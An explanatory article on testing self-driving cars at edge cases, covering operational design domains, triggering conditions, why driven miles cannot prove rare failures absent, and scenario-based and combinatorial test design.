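# Testing AI systems at the edge cases: reliability and safety of self-driving cars

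## What an edge case is, and how a self-driving car fails at one

A self-driving car uses sensors and software in place of a human driver. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, on the streets of American cities. Most of what these cars encounter is ordinary, such as marked lanes, traffic lights and other cars keeping to their side. Testing for these conditions is fairly simple because a car on the road meets them every day. It is much harder to test for rare situations that the software may handle badly. Engineers call these situations edge cases, and nobody has a complete list of them.

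One example of an edge case is a child stepping out from between two stopped vehicles, after dark, into the path of a self-driving car. Children, stopped vehicles and darkness are each familiar to any driver, but the combination is uncommon. It leaves very little time to react and strains nearly every part of the car's software at once.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and the limits of use

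Whether anyone can catch a mistake depends on the kind of system in the car. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a British Standards Institution vocabulary that has since been updated in a sixth edition, defines a driver assistance system as one that performs part of the driving task to support a human driver, who must keep supervising. Examples include automatic emergency braking and Tesla's FSD (Supervised), although the latter steers and brakes for long stretches. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis without needing a human to watch the road. The task includes making steering corrections within milliseconds and choosing a lane or gap within seconds, but not choosing the destination.

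The driver may still brake if an emergency braking system misses the child, but nobody in the car will brake if an ADS misses her. For this reason, Zhu (2025) argues in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, that an ADS has to be more reliable than driver assistance.

Developers also limit an ADS to the roads, speeds, weather and light they designed it for, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). When the car leaves that domain, or cannot finish its trip for some other reason, it has to reach what BSI calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a collision. On a motorway, that might mean stopping on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on.

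An operational design domain (ODD) can rule out some dangers entirely. A fleet that parks at dusk will never encounter a child in the road after dark. It may well encounter one at noon, though, because an ODD mostly describes conditions, and describing a residential street doesn't keep children from stepping into it. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that edge cases arise even inside a well-specified ODD.

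### From the sensor to the brake

The software of an ADS runs in stages, one after another, and any stage can fail even when no part is broken. Zhu summarizes the stages as sense, plan and act. A more detailed division lists sensing, perception, prediction and planning, followed by control software that moves the steering and brakes.

The car first collects data on the street with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. After dark, a camera gathers little light, and a dark jacket hardly stands out from the dark gap behind it. Adding lidar can make up for this weakness, but laser pulses do not pass through a van. Those sensors have no line of sight to the child until she clears the bumper.

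Perception software turns the data into a list of objects with positions and labels. A label can be wrong or missing even when the data is good. In the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving car safety, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. Similarly, if only the head and one shoulder of a small child show above a bonnet, the software may not label the child a pedestrian because too few of its training examples looked like that.

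Prediction software then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists both wrong behaviour predictions and missed detections as typical failures. The child may be standing in plain view between the bumpers, but if nearly everyone who stood like that in the training data stayed put, the software will probably predict that she will too, and the car will keep its speed.

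Planning software computes a path and a speed, and its plan can be dangerous even when it satisfies every rule the software has. Zhu gives the example of a car that leaves the required 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist but passes so fast that the cyclist still feels endangered. Speed also determines whether the car hits the child. If the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops before reaching her, but the faster one hits her at about 40 km/h, even though its sensors, perception and brakes all worked and it was within a 50 km/h limit.

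Errors also pass from one stage to the next, which makes it hard to tell which stage failed. In an example Zhu discusses, a car brakes hard for a plastic bag floating above the road. A better planner might have changed lanes instead, but Zhu assigns the failure to perception because the planner would probably not have braked if the bag had been labeled correctly. Zhu recommends that engineers record only the first stage that failed. This keeps the records simple but leaves out the planner's trouble with unidentified objects.

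### Why nobody can write the requirement down

An engineer can specify how much deceleration a brake must produce for a given pressure on the pedal, and a tester can measure whether a brake complies. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" can't be tested completely, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels and laser returns. Pedestrians crouch, carry umbrellas, push prams, wear costumes, and stand behind vans with only one arm showing.

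Developers therefore collect labelled examples in place of a specification, and a learning procedure adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. A test can measure how often the software finds the pedestrians in some set of images, but it cannot establish that the software finds pedestrians in general, because testers have no complete definition to check against.

More pictures of pedestrians would not fully solve this, because the meaning of a scene often depends on how familiar things combine. Koopman compares two scenes with a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any good training set. In one, the pole stands in the ground and the person rests a hand on it; the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round.

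The obvious repair, adding the missing examples, can fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its school buses. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, in which a single learned model does most of the processing from sensor data to driving. This makes it hard for engineers to work out which new data would change an unwanted behaviour.

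### Triggering conditions

Conventional safety engineering for cars deals with parts that break. BSI explains that, of the two international standards, the ISO 26262 series covers system failures, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a working system. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), traces such hazards to "functional insufficiencies". Either the specification leaves something out, such as an uncommon road sign, or the system's performance falls short, as when a camera system cannot tell a reflection on a wet road from a lane marking.

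An insufficiency can remain in the software for years without effect until a circumstance called a triggering condition activates it. Zhu gives the example of a car approaching a gantry over the road. The gantry is the triggering condition. Flawed classification software labels it as a wall, the car brakes for no reason, and a vehicle following too closely hits the car from behind. Without that second vehicle, the same error would only have jolted the passengers. In the case of the child, the triggering conditions are the darkness and the dark jacket, the insufficiency is weak detection of small, half-hidden figures, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car does not brake.

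Triggering conditions depend on the system. For example, low sun may dazzle cameras but leave lidar unaffected. Zhu states explicitly that these conditions don't have to be extreme values. Koopman gives the example of a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. If the training data came only from dry days and wet days, the software may arbitrarily treat the damp road as either dry or wet, although it is physically clearly between the two.

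### Edge case, corner case, worst case

In the broad sense, an edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system may handle badly. Some definitions are narrower. BSI defines an edge case as one rare but plausible value of a single parameter, such as the speed of an unusually fast runner, and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more values. By that definition, the child between the vehicles after dark is a corner case.

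Few writers keep to the distinction. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that many papers treat the terms as synonyms. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) use "corner case" for the data with the highest risk, so their definition includes severity, while others define the term by rarity alone. ARCADE (2021), a European workshop on edge cases, recorded that an industry specification and a United Nations working group gave the term different definitions.

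Researchers disagree about whether an edge case has to be rare in the world or only in the training data. An older definition by Koopman and co-authors, which Rahmani and colleagues quote, covers rare situations that will still come up often enough in a large fleet to cause trouble. Once engineers have found and handled such a situation, it is no longer an edge case. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses a similar rule, under which a corner case stops being one when it enters the training set.

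Koopman now goes further and counts as an edge case anything under-represented in training, however common it is on the street. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps, including the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses, do not qualify as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. They do qualify under Koopman's definition, but a company cannot excuse them as freak events. The drawback of his definition is that testers can often apply it only after a failure, since he accepts that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Rarity is more useful for planning tests because road data can at least help to estimate it.

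A worst case is the most severe outcome within stated bounds, regardless of how likely it is. If the ODD caps the car's speed at 50 km/h, the worst case for the child is an impact at 50 km/h with no braking, and a missed detection on an ordinary evening could cause it. A parked vehicle covered in foam, which is on Zhu's list of difficult conditions, is rare, but it may cause nothing worse than a car that refuses to park. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) analyses likelihood and severity separately. Rain makes a car more likely to brake too weakly, but the framework leaves rain out when it assesses the consequences, because the consequence is a collision with or without rain. Similarly, darkness makes the car more likely to fail to brake for the child but doesn't change how hard a given impact is.

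### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a system does its task, and safety concerns how often it causes harm. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that traditional car companies have learned that the standard is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. That is 3 failures in 100,000 instead of 100. This figure measures reliability, so a car that met it could still be unsafe if those three failures were failures to brake for children.

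A car can also be safe without being reliable. A robotaxi that pulls over on a quiet street whenever a shadow moves between two vans seldom finishes a trip, but it hurts nobody. The same behavior would be dangerous on a fast road, as the collision under the gantry suggests.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous for a given system and whether its developers know about them. The child's case can fall into any of the four resulting areas.

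| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: she crosses in full view under a street lamp, and tests have shown that the car stops | Area 2: she steps out from between vehicles after dark, and tests have shown that the car brakes too late |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: she carries a kite; nobody has tested this, and the car would stop | Area 3: she wears a costume that the perception software would miss, and nobody has tried it |

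One description can fall into more than one of these areas. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) uses "logical scenario" for a description that gives ranges for its parameters, and "concrete scenario" for one that gives a single value for each. Here the parameters include the child's speed and distance, and the car may stop for her at 25 metres but hit her at 12.

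*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a situation moves through the scheme. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit in a simulated run, it exposes a scenario from Area 3. Engineers record the scenario, which moves it to Area 2, and then work on a correction until they can show that the risk is acceptable, which moves it to Area 1. Testing alone therefore makes an unknown hazard known, but the car is no safer until somebody acts on the result.

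According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires developers to evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately. They must also show that the residual risk from unknown hazards, the risk that remains after testing and correction, meets set criteria, and they must keep monitoring the system once it is in use. The requirement on unknown hazards is hard to meet because engineers cannot list the scenarios in Area 3 and check them one by one, as they can in Area 2. They can only estimate the size of Area 3 indirectly.

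Software updates can also change which situations are hazardous. Zhu describes an ADS that takes traffic signs from a stored map, so a sticker on a sign does not affect it. A later release adds sign recognition by camera, and the sticker can now cause a misreading. Testers had good reason to ignore the sticker before the update, but it is now a hazard even though the street has not changed.

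## Why driving more miles cannot prove the absence of rare failures

The most direct way to find unknown hazards is to drive a fleet of cars, log the miles and count the failures. This works well for frequent failures but badly for deaths. Human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet several times more dangerous could still drive tens of millions of miles without killing anyone.

### How many clean miles it takes

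Suppose a car has the same chance r of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened before. The car gets through one mile with probability 1 − r and through n miles with probability (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

To show with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below r per mile, a tester needs enough miles without a failure that a car with a rate of r or worse would match the record at most 5% of the time. At a rate of r, the probability of completing n miles without a failure is e^(−rn), which equals 0.05 when n is ln(20)/r, or about 3/r miles.

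In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a tester needs about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. At the same confidence level, that record could only rule out a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

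The 95% confidence level means that a car at least as deadly as human drivers would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

### Showing that the car is better than people

Passing this test shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is better, a tester has to compare two death rates, and both counts vary by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference at 95% confidence. Even then, the test would fail to detect the improvement half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% (80% power) takes 11 billion miles.

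Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% better would cause about 99. A count near 99 typically varies by about 10 either way, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. About 99 people would therefore die in the test before it established the improvement. If the car were only 5% better, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

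Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
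| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driverless fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, so they can cover the required miles sooner, but they still need to drive just as many. Kalra and Paddock also chose assumptions that keep the required mileage low. They treated the death rate for human driving as known exactly, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and many crashes are missing from the official figures. Their benchmark covers all American driving, including motorcycles, so it is a poor match for a taxi that stays on city streets in good weather.

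The paper mentions an easier aim, which is to show that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the car is really 20% better and the tester only has to rule out that it is more than 10% worse, the paper's formula gives about 5 billion miles. That is less than half of 11 billion, but still far more than a developer could drive in testing before launch.

### What breaks the sum

If one death occurs during the test, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total, instead of 275 million, to support the same claim. The tester also has to set the test's length in advance. Someone who plans for 275 million miles, sees a death and extends the test to 435 million gives the car two chances to pass. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

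In practice, engineers would change the software after a death, so the miles already driven would have tested a version no longer in use. *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the RAND report, adds that developers will improve the car during a test that lasts years, so they may need even more miles to prove that the changed car is safe. If the 100 cars received new software every six weeks, they would drive only about 2.5 million miles on each version. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above about 100 times the human rate.

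Miles driven before an update still seem relevant, since most of the software usually stays the same. But someone has to judge how much of that record still applies, based on what the update changed.

Moving to a new city can change a car's failure rate even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles on lit roads and 5 on unlit ones. If 5% of its driving is on unlit roads, its overall rate is about 0.35, well below the human figure. If it then moves to a city where that share is 30%, its rate rises to about 1.6, well above the human figure. The record from the first city was accurate, but only for that city's mix of roads. Software engineers call the situations a system encounters, and how often each occurs, its operational profile.

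The calculation also treats failures as independent. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights can put hundreds of them in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that software updates and changing surroundings can violate the assumptions of a constant failure rate and independent failures, but still consider models based on these assumptions a useful approximation. That seems fair for a single software version in a stable area, but much less so for an expanding fleet.

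### A few common hazards or very many rare ones

A count of failures also doesn't show how many different causes they have. In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. The first world has 1,000 types of hazard, each occurring once per 10 million miles, and the second has 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. A developer drives 100 million miles in each world and fixes every type of hazard the cars meet.

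| | 1,000 types, each once per 10 million miles | 100,000 types, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards met during the test | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Average meetings per type | 10 | 0.1 |
| Types never met | probably none | about 90,500 |
| Hazard rate after all the fixes | probably zero | one per 11,000 miles |

In the world with 1,000 types, the chance of missing a given type is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In the world with 100,000 types, it is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, so the developer there has fixed about 9,500 separate problems but lowered the car's hazard rate by only about 10%. Halving the original rate would take almost 700 million miles of driving, even if every fix worked.

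Koopman (2018) made the heavy-tail argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. A distribution has a heavy tail when there are so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large part of the risk. In his example, test cars encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drive a billion miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, the cars encounter each about ten times. If there are 100,000, they encounter about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a developer who only test-drives cars and fixes the failures might never make them acceptably safe. The car would also need a way to detect that it is facing a surprise.

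Nobody has shown how heavy the real tail is, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Its effective weight depends partly on how well fixes carry over to similar situations. If training on one child in a costume enables the software to recognise children in any costume, hundreds of apparent types are really one. If retraining fails even for the situation it was meant to fix, as apparently happened with Waymo and the school buses, the table is too optimistic. Koopman now thinks developers are at least a decade away from catching enough edge cases to make the remaining ones tolerable, if they can do it at all.

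### Estimating the share of hazards still unseen

A test log contains some evidence about which of the two worlds the car is in. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next hazard will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of hazards seen.

Suppose a fleet has logged 20 hazards. Six were lorries unloading in the lane, five were cyclists riding against the traffic and four were flooded dips in the road. The other five each happened once: a fallen tree, a loose horse, a mattress, a street parade and a man carrying a mirror. The share of hazards seen only once, 5/20, is an estimate of the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind, so that chance is about 25%.

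This works because each of the 20 hazards in the log can be treated as new and compared with the other 19. Five are of a type that appears only once in the log, so only those five would have been unfamiliar to a tester who had already seen the other 19.

In the world with 1,000 types, a log of 100 million miles would contain about 10,000 hazards. Probably no type would appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 9,050 would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be about 90%. Dividing 9,050 by 100 million miles gives one new type of hazard per 11,000 miles, which matches the rate left after all the fixes. A developer can therefore use the log to tell when fixing the hazards the cars have already met will achieve little.

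The estimate doesn't identify the next hazard or its severity. With only 20 entries, it is also very rough. It depends on how finely engineers sort hazards into types, and it is based only on hazards that somebody noticed. It applies only while the car keeps driving in the same mix of conditions, so an estimate from a fleet in Phoenix doesn't cover snow in Boston.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to count. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to train software to predict "criticality", the probability that a dangerous event will happen within a given time. They call the difficulty they faced the "curse of rarity". Dangerous moments make up a tiny part of the data, and describing each one takes many variables, such as the position and speed of every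 nearby road user, so the few dangerous examples are scattered thinly over a huge range of possible situations.

If one moment in a million is dangerous, software that always predicts safety is right 99.9999% of the time but useless. Software that catches every dangerous moment but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the safe ones produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real danger. Bai and colleagues found that existing methods tend either to miss dangerous events or to be too cautious. Their own method trains in stages, increasing the proportion of dangerous events in the data at each stage.

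*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that driving enough miles to measure the risk is impractical even in simulation, because nearly all the simulated miles are uneventful. The paper uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

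They also warn against looking only for strange situations, citing a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are harmless. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes could happen there even if each mile in unusual conditions were many times more dangerous.

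### Scenario-based tests need statistics too

Because waiting for rare events takes so long, developers also use scenario-based testing, in which they set up dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track. Zhao and colleagues argue that this approach lacks the statistical basis to support a safety claim. Even a team that has tested every situation on its list does not know how often the car will crash on the road, because a coverage score does not account for how often each situation occurs.

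One proposal is to estimate the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. A tester multiplies how often each logical scenario occurs by how often the car fails in it, then adds up the results. For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from between vehicles in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios, and the car fails 10% of the time. Another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 100 scenarios, and the car fails 0.2% of the time. The pedestrian scenario adds one failure per 100,000 scenarios, while cutting in adds two, even though the car's failure rate in tests is 50 times higher in the pedestrian scenario. The pedestrian scenario may still deserve priority because its failures do more harm, but to decide, a tester needs to know both how often each scenario occurs and how often the car fails in it.

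Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal use. Removing 1,000 of them prevents as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A search for unusual scenarios may find mostly 5,000-year bugs, while ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that cause failures more often.

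The comparison between scenario-based testing and ordinary driving modelled a car with a single fault, which engineers remove completely as soon as a test reveals it. Neither method was always better. Suppose a tester divides the tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, so that each gets 1%. If the fault lies in a scenario that makes up 0.01% of real driving, scenario-based testing gives that scenario 100 times as many tests as ordinary driving would. If the scenario makes up 20% of real driving, it gets one-twentieth as many. The model is deliberately simple, and real fixes can fail or introduce new faults. Still, it shows that a tester needs to know the operational profile, meaning how often each scenario occurs in real driving, to choose between the methods.

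A car's result on one test may also be a poor guide to its result on a similar one. Testers often assume that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) and found that this was false for most of them. A car might brake for a child 12 metres ahead yet hit one at 20 metres because, with more room, it steers to avoid her instead of braking. In such cases, testing only the hardest version can miss failures in easier ones. These results do not establish that commercial robotaxis have the same flaw, but they do mean that a developer who relies on the assumption has to test it.

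### Getting by with fewer miles

Developers begin a road test with evidence from design reviews, simulations and earlier versions of the system. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the results from the new miles. Before the test, the tester states how probable different failure rates are, then revises those probabilities as the results come in.

An optimistic starting belief can influence the result more than the test miles do. Zhao and colleagues favour conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states only what the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that engineers are 90% confident before the test that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one, and claim nothing more. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies on a rate just above the human one. The engineers would then need about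 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, instead of the 275 million required without prior evidence.

The saving depends heavily on starting with 90% confidence. The requirement is about 159 million miles if the starting confidence is 80%, and about 300 million if it is 50%, more than the ordinary method needs. The engineers therefore have to defend their starting figure to somebody who doubts it, and Zhao and colleagues regard finding suitable figures for self-driving cars as an open problem.

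Testers can also reduce the miles needed by counting more frequent events, such as crashes, instead of deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, so a fleet can compare its crash rate with theirs after tens of millions of miles instead of billions. To draw a conclusion about deaths, however, the tester has to assume that the ratio of crashes to deaths is similar for driverless cars, and it may not be. A fleet with half the human crash rate but one death in every 60 crashes would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 50% more than human drivers. Driverless cars could also have fewer deaths per crash than human drivers if they avoid fast, violent crashes and have mostly minor ones.

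A tester can make a proxy deliberately strict. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes an example from ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking, in which the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Most needless braking does not lead to a collision, so a system that meets this limit should cause far fewer collisions than that. However, showing that a system meets a stricter limit takes more test driving.

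The same paper reviews the known ways of reducing test mileage and finds missing steps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. None can fully replace driving on real roads. It also notes that a draft international specification suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for current driver assistance. But if engineers calculated the distance for more automated cars the way they do for driver assistance, it would be too great for anyone to drive.

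## How test scenarios are designed and their coverage measured

Scenario-based testing lets testers repeat a rare situation, such as a child stepping into the road after dark, and vary the child's height, the wetness of the road or the speed of the car. To do this well, they need ways to choose which situations to set up and to measure how much they have tested.

According to Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, developers before 2017 relied mainly on long road drives and test cases written by experts. The usual method goes back to PEGASUS, a German research project that published it in 2019. PEGASUS divided the driving environment into six layers, from road geometry to weather. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) explain in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that this structure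 helps engineers break a vast range of situations into logical scenarios, which they can explore in simulation, on proving grounds and on public roads.

### From the ODD to a logical scenario

Engineers begin by describing the ODD as a list of attributes. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to serve one city by day and night, at up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow. Its list would include road types, road users, light levels and weather conditions. Parked vehicles, children and darkness are on the list, so the company has to test for them.

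The engineers then list hazards by asking how each of the car's actions could go wrong. The car could brake for a pedestrian too late, too gently or not at all, or it could brake hard when nobody is there. For each hazard, they list the triggering conditions that might cause it. Late braking could come from darkness, dark clothing, a vehicle that hides the pedestrian, or a wet road that reflects headlights.

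Next, engineers describe the situation at three levels of detail. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) credits these levels to Menzel and co-authors. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words, such as "after dark, a child steps out from between two parked vehicles into the path of the car". Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by specifying parameter ranges, then choose values from those ranges to create concrete scenarios. A concrete scenario becomes a test case once testers add criteria for passing it.

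If a logical scenario's parameter ranges are V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ, the scenario is the space V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ, and each concrete scenario is one point in it. Engineers can add constraints to rule out impossible combinations, such as a downpour on a dry road. They can also assign probabilities so that common combinations count for more than rare ones.

Many of the ranges are continuous, so testers usually pick a few values from each. Here is one possible version of the child scenario, with values chosen for illustration:

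| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, dusk, bright street lamps, dim street lamps, no lamps |
| Child's height | 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 cm |
| Child's speed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 m/s |
| Clothing | white, yellow, red, dark blue, black |
| Gap between the parked vehicles | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 m |
| Height of the vehicle hiding her | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3 m |
| Distance from the parked vehicles to the car's path | 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 5 m |
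| Car's speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |
| Car's distance when she appears | 8, 12, 20, 30, 40 m |
| Road surface | dry, damp, wet, puddles, standing water |

Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, one computer needs about three years to run them all, and a thousand computers need a little over a day. On a test track, at ten minutes per run, they would take about 186 years around the clock. Using ten values per parameter would raise the number to 10 billion. These counts cover only one functional scenario, and a city requires many.

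### What each source of scenarios misses

Engineers get their scenarios and parameter ranges from crash databases, recorded driving and expert analysis.

Crash databases contain situations that have already hurt people, so they are a source of realistic test cases. However, most of the crashes involved human drivers, who make different mistakes from software. A driver looking at a phone may miss a child in daylight, while perception software may miss her because she is wearing a costume. Crash reports also tend to lack the numbers that a logical scenario needs. An officer may write that a child ran out after dark, but will seldom know how fast she was running or how wide the gap was.

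Recorded driving can supply these numbers. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses about 18 million records from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars to study two scenarios based on a United Nations regulation. In one, the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down. The parameters of this scenario are the two vehicles' speeds, the distance between them, how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how quickly the braking builds up.

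A tester can multiply the separate probabilities of parameter values to find the probability of a combination only if the parameters are independent. Suppose 20% of pedestrians cross in the dark and 10% of pedestrians are children. Multiplying gives 2% for children crossing in the dark, but if most children are at home by then, the true share might be 0.5%. A tester who used the 2% figure would overestimate this part of the risk fourfold.

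The Mercedes-Benz cars sent a record only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation. The data can therefore show how hard vehicles brake in situations the systems detected, but a child they missed might leave no record. Neurohr and colleagues point out that data-driven methods in general depend on everything relevant leaving a trace in the data. Engineers also have to argue that their recording locations are representative of the ODD. Even a good recording programme will capture few rare events, a problem that Zhou and colleagues found reported in seven of the studies they reviewed.

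Experts can reason from how a sensor works, or from a traffic law, to a hazard that no car has recorded. But Neurohr and colleagues note that experts cannot guarantee a complete list or work through very large numbers of combinations in their heads. An expert will probably think of darkness, children and parked vans, but may not think of a small child in dark blue beside a tall van on a damp road.

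The sources of scenarios work better together. For example, experts can define the logical scenarios, while recordings supply the probabilities of their parameter values. The scenarios and probabilities still need updating, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and people may start to drive differently around driverless cars.

### Testing pairs and triples

Testers can't run every combination of parameter values on a track, so they need a smaller set. In combinatorial testing, they choose a set that includes every combination of values for any limited number of parameters at least once. Pairwise testing covers every combination of values for any two parameters, and three-way testing does the same for any three.

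Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them at once, because it contains one value of every parameter. This is why such a small set is enough:

| What the tests must include | Number of items | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | at least 25; a few dozen in practice |
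| Every triple of values | 15,000 | at least 125; a few hundred in practice |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise testing works well when one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. If the software misses anyone in black clothing on an unlit street, a pairwise set is certain to include a test with that combination. But it can miss a failure that needs three conditions. Consider a simpler version of the scenario, with only two values for each of three parameters:

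| Test | Light | Pedestrian | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | day | adult | clear |
| B | day | child | obstructed |
| C | dark | adult | obstructed |
| D | dark | child | clear |

These four tests include every possible pair of conditions, including a child in the dark, a child behind an obstruction, and an obstruction in the dark. But no test has a child behind an obstruction in the dark. If the software fails only when all three conditions occur together, the car passes every test, and the tester can correctly report 100% pairwise coverage.

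With five values per parameter, a pairwise set of 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of light, the child's height and the height of the vehicle hiding the child, so at least 85 are missing. Three-way testing would include them all, but it could miss a failure that also requires dark clothing. Testing combinations of more parameters requires many more tests and can still miss failures that depend on one additional parameter.

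Mühlenstädt and Bause report that developers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three at most. They cite Menzel and co-authors, who had already noted, when setting out the three levels of scenario, that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

Testers can also choose concrete scenarios by sampling them at random in proportion to how often they occur, or by searching for the most dangerous ones. Neurohr and colleagues identify a weakness in each approach. Sampling by frequency assumes that common situations matter most, although an unlikely combination may be the dangerous one. A search for danger depends on a formula for measuring it, and may find one dangerous region of the parameter space but miss a separate one. Such searches are now largely automated and usually run in simulation.

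### Simulation, track or road

After choosing the concrete scenarios, testers decide where to run each one. Simulation gives them full control and puts nobody at risk, so it suits large numbers of runs and very dangerous scenarios. On a track, they can test real sensors on a wet road with a child dummy, but a few dozen runs can take a week. Only public roads have real traffic, but testers cannot and should not arrange for a child to run out there.

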